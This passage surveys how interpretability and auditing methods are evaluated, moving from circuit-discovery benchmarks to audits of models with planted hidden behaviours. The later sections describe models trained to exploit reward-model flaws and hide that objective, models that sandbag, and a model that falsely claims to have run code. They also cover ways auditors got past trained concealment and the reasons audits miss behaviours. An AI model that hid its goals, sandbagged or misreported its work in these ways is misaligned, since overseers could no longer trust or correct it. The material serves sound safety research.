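ACDC's makers also tested it on circuits that researchers had found by hand in ordinary trained networks. As Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ACDC goes through the connections in the whole network and removes each one it can while keeping the score on the task within a set tolerance. The remaining connections are the circuit. Each attempted removal takes a run of the network, which makes ACDC much slower than methods based on gradients.

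A circuit found by hand comes from the kind of network people want to understand, but identifying it took an interpretability method, so it may be wrong. Gupta and colleagues call such circuits "possibly unreliable", and Lindner and colleagues give an example. Researchers had proposed that induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, account for how language models learn from their prompts. Later work showed that this explanation needed changes even for small models.

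An error in the answer key can put a worse method ahead of a better one. Suppose the makers of the invented method adapt it to find circuits and test it on a network whose circuit has 20 parts. The answer key is an earlier hand analysis that lists 20 parts, but only 16 of them belong to the circuit. If the invented method makes the same mistakes, it returns the same list and scores 20 out of 20, although 4 of its parts are wrong. A better method that returned the true circuit would match the key on only 16 parts and score 80%. This mistake is realistic because people and programs often find circuits in the same way, by changing parts of a network and watching the output. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement between the two microscopes that showed the dense bodies.

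### Benchmarks since 2025

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, includes four ordinary networks and a fifth with a known circuit, which the researchers trained in the style of InterpBench. The ordinary networks range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark covers four tasks: the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and grade-school science.

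Nobody knows the right circuits in the four ordinary networks, so Mueller and colleagues grade the circuits each method finds there by faithfulness. They use each method to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combine the results into two scores. One measures how well the circuits do the task, and the other measures how closely they match the whole network's behavior, including the effects of any parts that make its answers worse. Earlier papers often called both "faithfulness", although a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

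Methods that estimate importance from gradients and those that learn which parts to switch off did best at finding circuits. In a separate contest to find where a network stores a particular concept, methods that learned from labeled examples did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that re-expresses a network's activity as a large number of rarely active features, did no better than the network's own neurons.

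MIB also protects against tuning methods to the benchmark. Its final test data are private, and Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose two tasks that researchers had studied heavily and two that they had not. A method adjusted until it worked on the Mary and John task would have less of an advantage on the science questions. But on the four ordinary networks, a high score means that a method finds small sets of parts that reproduce the behavior. It does not establish that these parts normally produce it.

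Faithfulness scores are also less exact than they look. According to Seth and colleagues, changing how researchers ablate the parts outside a circuit can reverse the ranking of methods. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each score as an estimate from a sample of interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a margin of error of ε with 95% confidence is guaranteed if the number of interventions n satisfies

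n ≥ ln(40) / (2ε²)

This gives 738 interventions for a margin of 0.05 and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. The calculation holds only if researchers fix n beforehand, since someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will tend to report too high a score. Asiaee applied this kind of analysis to circuits in GPT-2 Small and found no statistical support for some apparent differences between methods. The score also depends on which interventions researchers choose. A simplified model may match a network well when they swap a tenth of its internal variables at a time but badly when they swap half.

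### Several circuits for one behavior

All of these tests assume that there is one right circuit to find. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that this assumption can be wrong, as Sun and Toneva (2026) recount in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. One algorithm can match several circuits in a network, and one circuit can match several algorithms. The problem arises whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and try to interpret it. Chen and colleagues (2026) argued that a language model can have several faithful circuits for the same task, with few parts in common.

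A network with backup parts can have more than one faithful circuit. Suppose that either of two attention heads can supply the name "Mary". A circuit with only the first head is faithful, and so is a circuit with only the second. The two circuits suggest different accounts of which head supplies the name, and measuring faithfulness can't show which account is right.

Even the question of whether two networks share a circuit may not have a clear answer. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were held at zero, and listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each network's circuit. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

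On problems that both networks solved, the overlap was 0.67, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, presumably favoring the same low-numbered heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. Nearly all of the agreement had come from the tie-breaking rule, which most papers would not mention.

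Another of their figures is less impressive when compared with chance. When they extracted a circuit twice from the same network, the groups of connections in the two versions overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. Random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77 in the network with 75% of its weights at zero.

The two networks may use different heads for the same job, so the low overlap between their circuits doesn't show that either circuit is wrong. Sheng and Fu knew the rules of the proofs but not the networks' mechanisms, so they couldn't check the circuits against a known answer. Some of their results were stable, such as the ranking of training conditions by circuit size, which stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented the attention heads. They recommend that researchers report the extraction rule, the thresholds, the tie-breaking method and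 a random baseline. Simmons and colleagues asked psychologists for the same kind of disclosure.

If a behavior has several faithful circuits, a recovery rate has no clear meaning. Suppose a network has three equally good circuits for a task and the answer key lists one of them. A method that returns one of the three at random is always right but scores about 33%. The testers could accept any faithful circuit, but then they would be measuring faithfulness again and would not need an answer key. InterpBench mostly avoids the problem because its networks have no working parts outside the planted circuit. It therefore doesn't test how methods handle multiple faithful circuits, which they may well face in ordinary networks.

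Some explanations are still better than others. Researchers can test whether a set of parts is enough to produce a behavior, and whether the behavior disappears without it. Which test matters depends on their goal. Researchers who want to remove a behavior from a network have to find the backup parts too, but one accurate account of how the network usually works may be enough to predict its mistakes.

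Researchers can also sometimes use internal activity to tell apart networks that give nearly the same answers but use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Using the InterpBench technique, they made 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. They then compared the networks' internal activity on a scale where 1 means the activity gives no way to tell two algorithms apart. The average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

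They also tried the measure on two families of language models that do the Mary and John task, GPT-2 and Pythia. The measure showed a difference between the families, which agrees with the circuits that earlier researchers had found. This is weaker support, because those circuits may themselves be unreliable.

### Making a trained network easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code rather than planting a mechanism in them. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections and people could hope to trace them. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

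For each of 20 simple tasks, they then cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. Early in the network, one signal indicates that a quotation mark is present and another indicates its kind. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model still did this task when Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, and it did very badly when they ablated only the circuit.

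The strongest evidence comes from a task in which the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another. Gao and colleagues found that the model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the model should fail to notice the nesting in long lists. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Knowing the circuit made it possible to predict a mistake that the model's usual answers gave little reason to expect. Duede recommends this approach. The ordinary models' failure suggests that they average in a similar way, although they could have failed for another reason.

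Gao and colleagues studied three circuits closely by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so the three are not a random sample of a network's behaviors, just as textbook formulas are not a random sample of all laws. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. It is still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

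To explain an existing ordinary model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. They describe the results as preliminary. Anyone who uses the sparse model this way has to show that it computes its answers the way the ordinary one does, and matching answers are not enough. Sheng and Fu's ordinary and sparse networks had the same architecture and learned the same proofs, but they had no bridges between them, and their circuits shared few attention heads.

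## Testing interpretability methods on planted hidden behaviours

A planted answer can also be a behavior, such as flattering users or pursuing a goal that the model won't admit to. The test is whether investigators can identify it. This is closer to what many people want interpretability methods to do, because AI companies audit their models for unwanted behavior before release, and the auditors don't know what they will find. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behavior a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of people.

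### Four teams and one concealed objective

The best-known test of this kind is a game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It went as follows:

1. They trained a language model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model learned to do whatever would earn a high grade, whether or not it helped the user.
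2. They trained it further to conceal this objective.
3. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model.
4. Three of the four teams found it.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful teams used sparse autoencoders to see which features were active. Marks and colleagues also got around the model's training to conceal by having it write the user's next message instead of its own, and by having it continue raw text outside the chat format.

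This was a proper blind test, and three successes out of four is a good result. But all four teams examined the same model, so the test covered only one planted objective. Even for that model, three out of four is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams also couldn't repeat the test once they knew the answer.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a program that can repeat an audit as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For example, one copy is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Another gives nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic.

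Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen the behavior. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behavior, planting method and concealment method.

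The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It chatted with the target, usually with one extra tool, and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each tool. Some of the results were:

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful audits |
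|---|---|
| A helper that wrote many texts for the target to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the target write users' messages in many situations | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal activity, meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

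The three best tools don't look inside the network. Tools that do were useful on models trained on documents with the milder concealment method, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. So a tool's success on one kind of planted model is a poor guide to its success on another, even when the planted behaviors are the same.

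Some of these failures were the investigator's fault. One model has a planted habit of cheating on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tool.

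Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviors in hundreds of models and trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behavior. An investigator with this add-on succeeded in 59% of audits on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

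Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a rebuilt version of the model from the 2025 game. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without it. But it never reported the objective behind all of them, which was to get high grades from reward models. The add-on can also fail by memorizing its training models. *WaXup* (2026), which uses 520 training models of the same kind, reports that an ordinary version of the add-on quickly memorized them.

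### A cue that the user does not suspect

AuditBench's investigator at least knows that there is something to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured how much this knowledge matters. They planted false cues, which are features of the training images that predict the right answer but are otherwise unrelated to it. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from children before puberty, so a network that estimated bone age could learn to look for the tag. Their other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

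They also checked that the planting had worked by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often it switched to the cue's class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then tested three kinds of explanation method. One highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's answer, another measures how much the network relies on a concept the user names, and the third lists the training images that had the most influence. When the experimenters knew the cue and used images that contained it, the first two kinds could reveal a visible cue such as the tag, but did less well with the blur. Someone who doesn't know the cue may have only ordinary images, and on those none of the methods could conclusively distinguish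 a network that relied on a cue from a normal one.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw explanations of a network that recognizes dog breeds and rated whether they would recommend using it. None of the explanation methods helped participants who had not been told about possible false cues. Among those who had been told, only the method based on named concepts helped, and only when the cues were visible.

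This is the closest published test of whether success on known cases carries over to unknown ones, because the networks and methods stayed the same and only the user's knowledge changed. A researcher who planted the tag and then looked for it would have concluded that the methods worked.

Later findings have been mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a common score for such methods and concluded that some may be effective for unknown cues. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting false cues a significant challenge. It notes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise on simple cues, but often fail on data unlike the training data and frequently find nothing.

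### The traces that planting leaves

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one because of how researchers plant it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models that had planted behaviours with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of random web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, and also added it back to the planted model, which exaggerated whatever the difference represented.

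The web text was unrelated to the planted behaviours, but 20% to 80% of the translated words were related to them, depending on the model and how the behaviour was planted. One model had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and its translated words included "cat" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues exaggerated the difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

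A language model acting as investigator received these clues and could put five questions to the planted model and the original. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the planted models. An investigator with the clues but no questions identified it for 82%, and one with fifty questions but no clues identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a network can reduce its errors by representing cake all the time. When they removed the difference, the models with planted behaviors got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, such as the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, left few traces or none. A behavior that a model learns in ordinary training may therefore leave no such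 traces.

In one study, mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. When there was as much unrelated text as original data, no investigator's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject.

Szablewski and colleagues tested more realistic ways of planting. They gave small language models three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations, and used seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that the models with a given habit showed it about equally often. One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another network's internal activity. Its results depended heavily on how the model had acquired the habit:

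- On the models they had planted directly, it identified the habit 41.1% of the time.
- On second models that had learned the habit from the answers of the first ones, the figure was 16.3%.
- On models that had acquired the habit through changes to a stage of their original training, it was 10.8%.

The last method probably most resembles the way a natural behavior arises. Mixing in unrelated data was less reliable than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. The strongest results came from comparing a model with the one it was made from, and an auditor of a new model may have nothing suitable to compare it with. The models had about a billion parameters and harmless habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones.

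Planting can also make a behavior harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that one set of released models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and that their reasoning no longer read like the original model's. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' project, a tool that translates internal activity into words worked better when the planted model had kept more of its general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A detection rate on planted models could therefore be too high or too low, though most of the evidence suggests it is too high.

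### The earlier checks, applied to audits

Planting behaviours artificially affects a detection rate much as spectrum bias does in medicine. Tests on planted behaviours also have problems with the other checks that apply to rediscovery tests.

AuditBench instructs its investigator to identify the planted behavior. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses the same investigator to look for planted preferences, and also tells it what class of behavior to expect, though not the subject of the preference. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that even a general warning can make a difference.

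All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behavior, so a tool's success rate is a recovery rate and doesn't measure false alarms. The 2025 game had no clean models either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some in a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless, and could give any of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. A second team spent up to 160 hours working on the models and flagged four as sandbaggers, but only one was. Flagging all five would have been right about two. In a later phase, when this second team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

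Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to estimate error rates, but the result is a good reason not to rely on success rates from tests without controls. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on has a similar problem, because it tends to report some of the behaviors it was trained on even in models that don't have them. It reported something like sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from Taylor and colleagues' two sandbaggers, and in 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not sandbag. A single such report is therefore only about twice as likely to come from a sandbagger's answer as from a comparable model's.

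The marking is often lenient. A success in AuditBench means that one of ten guesses was right, much as some benchmarks credit a program for a correct formula anywhere in its list. The 91% in Minder and colleagues' study is the share of models whose broad subject the investigator named. The investigator earned one of the top two grades for only 30% of all the models. But the marking can also be too harsh. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the habits that Llama already had, so an investigator who correctly reported one of those would get no credit.

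### What "nothing found" means

A method's detection rate on models with planted behaviours is good evidence of how well it will work on other models with behaviours planted in the same way, and it can help auditors choose between tools for such models. To apply the rate to an ordinary model, an auditor also needs the method's false-alarm rate and a guess about how common hidden behaviours are.

Suppose the makers of the invented method adapt it to look for hidden behaviors. It finds 60% of planted ones and reports a behavior in 20% of clean models. Suppose also that 1 in 10 ordinary models has a hidden behavior of the kind sought. The detection rate for natural behaviors might be the same 60%, or it might fall in the same proportion as the activation oracle's (from 41.1% to 16.3%), which would make it about 24%. All of the numbers for the method are invented:

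| Detection rate for natural behaviors | Chance of a hidden behavior if the method reports one | Chance if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 24% | 12% | 9.5% |

Before the audit, the chance that the model had a hidden behavior was 10%. Finding nothing roughly halves that chance if natural behaviors are as easy to find as planted ones, but hardly changes it if they are harder to find.

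An auditor can check a reported behavior by trying to make the model show it, but there is no similar way to check an audit that found nothing. Repeating the audit helps if the misses are due to luck, but not if the tool can't detect the behavior at all. With chat alone, for instance, AuditBench's investigator found the skepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits of one model. At that rate, another 16 independent audits would have a 64% chance of finding it at least once.

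Auditors who find nothing should report what their audit could have found. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes the same omission in research on test questions that leak into a model's training data, where none of the earlier methods for auditing whole datasets came with a statement of how much contamination it had the power to detect. Auditors of hidden behavior could plant a weak behavior in a copy of the model, then have people who don't know which is which audit both the copy and the original. The Argonne physicists did something similar with carbon-14, but their surrogate was harder to detect than the real signal, while planted behaviors are often easier to find than more realistic ones. An audit that finds nothing is therefore mainly evidence against behaviors that are as easy to find as the planted ones.

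### The reply that only planted cases have an answer

Defenders of these tests can reply that nobody knows an ordinary model's hidden behaviors, so researchers can check a method's answers only against planted ones. They can also argue that a method that fails on planted behaviors probably won't find natural ones, even if success on planted ones doesn't show that it will.

The first point is mostly right, but there are exceptions. A search that takes a lot of compute sometimes finds a natural behaviour, and researchers can then test whether a method that needs less compute finds it too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen3.6, a language model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Other researchers had discovered these false claims by searching through a very large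 number of prompts. The same search had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

Kane and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 on blatant examples of each behavior, but let training change only a small random share of the adjustable parameters. They expected a model to learn a behavior more easily if it already had it. With 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of the full-training level for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviors. This is better evidence about natural behaviors than another success on planted ones, and the experiment included controls. However, the auditor has to know in advance which behavior to test for, as did the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues told about the false cue. Kane and colleagues also did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

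A change meant to make AuditBench's models more honest lowered the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, which is a good reason not to use it in its present form. But a method can fail on a planted model for reasons that would not apply to an ordinary one. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than one that came to do so by accident. Wang and colleagues found that some models are harder to interpret because planting the behaviour damaged them. A failure is stronger evidence against a method when the testers have checked that the planted model can still do what the original could. According to Wang and colleagues, none of 11 earlier studies that planted behaviours fully reported whether the models could still hold an ordinary conversation.
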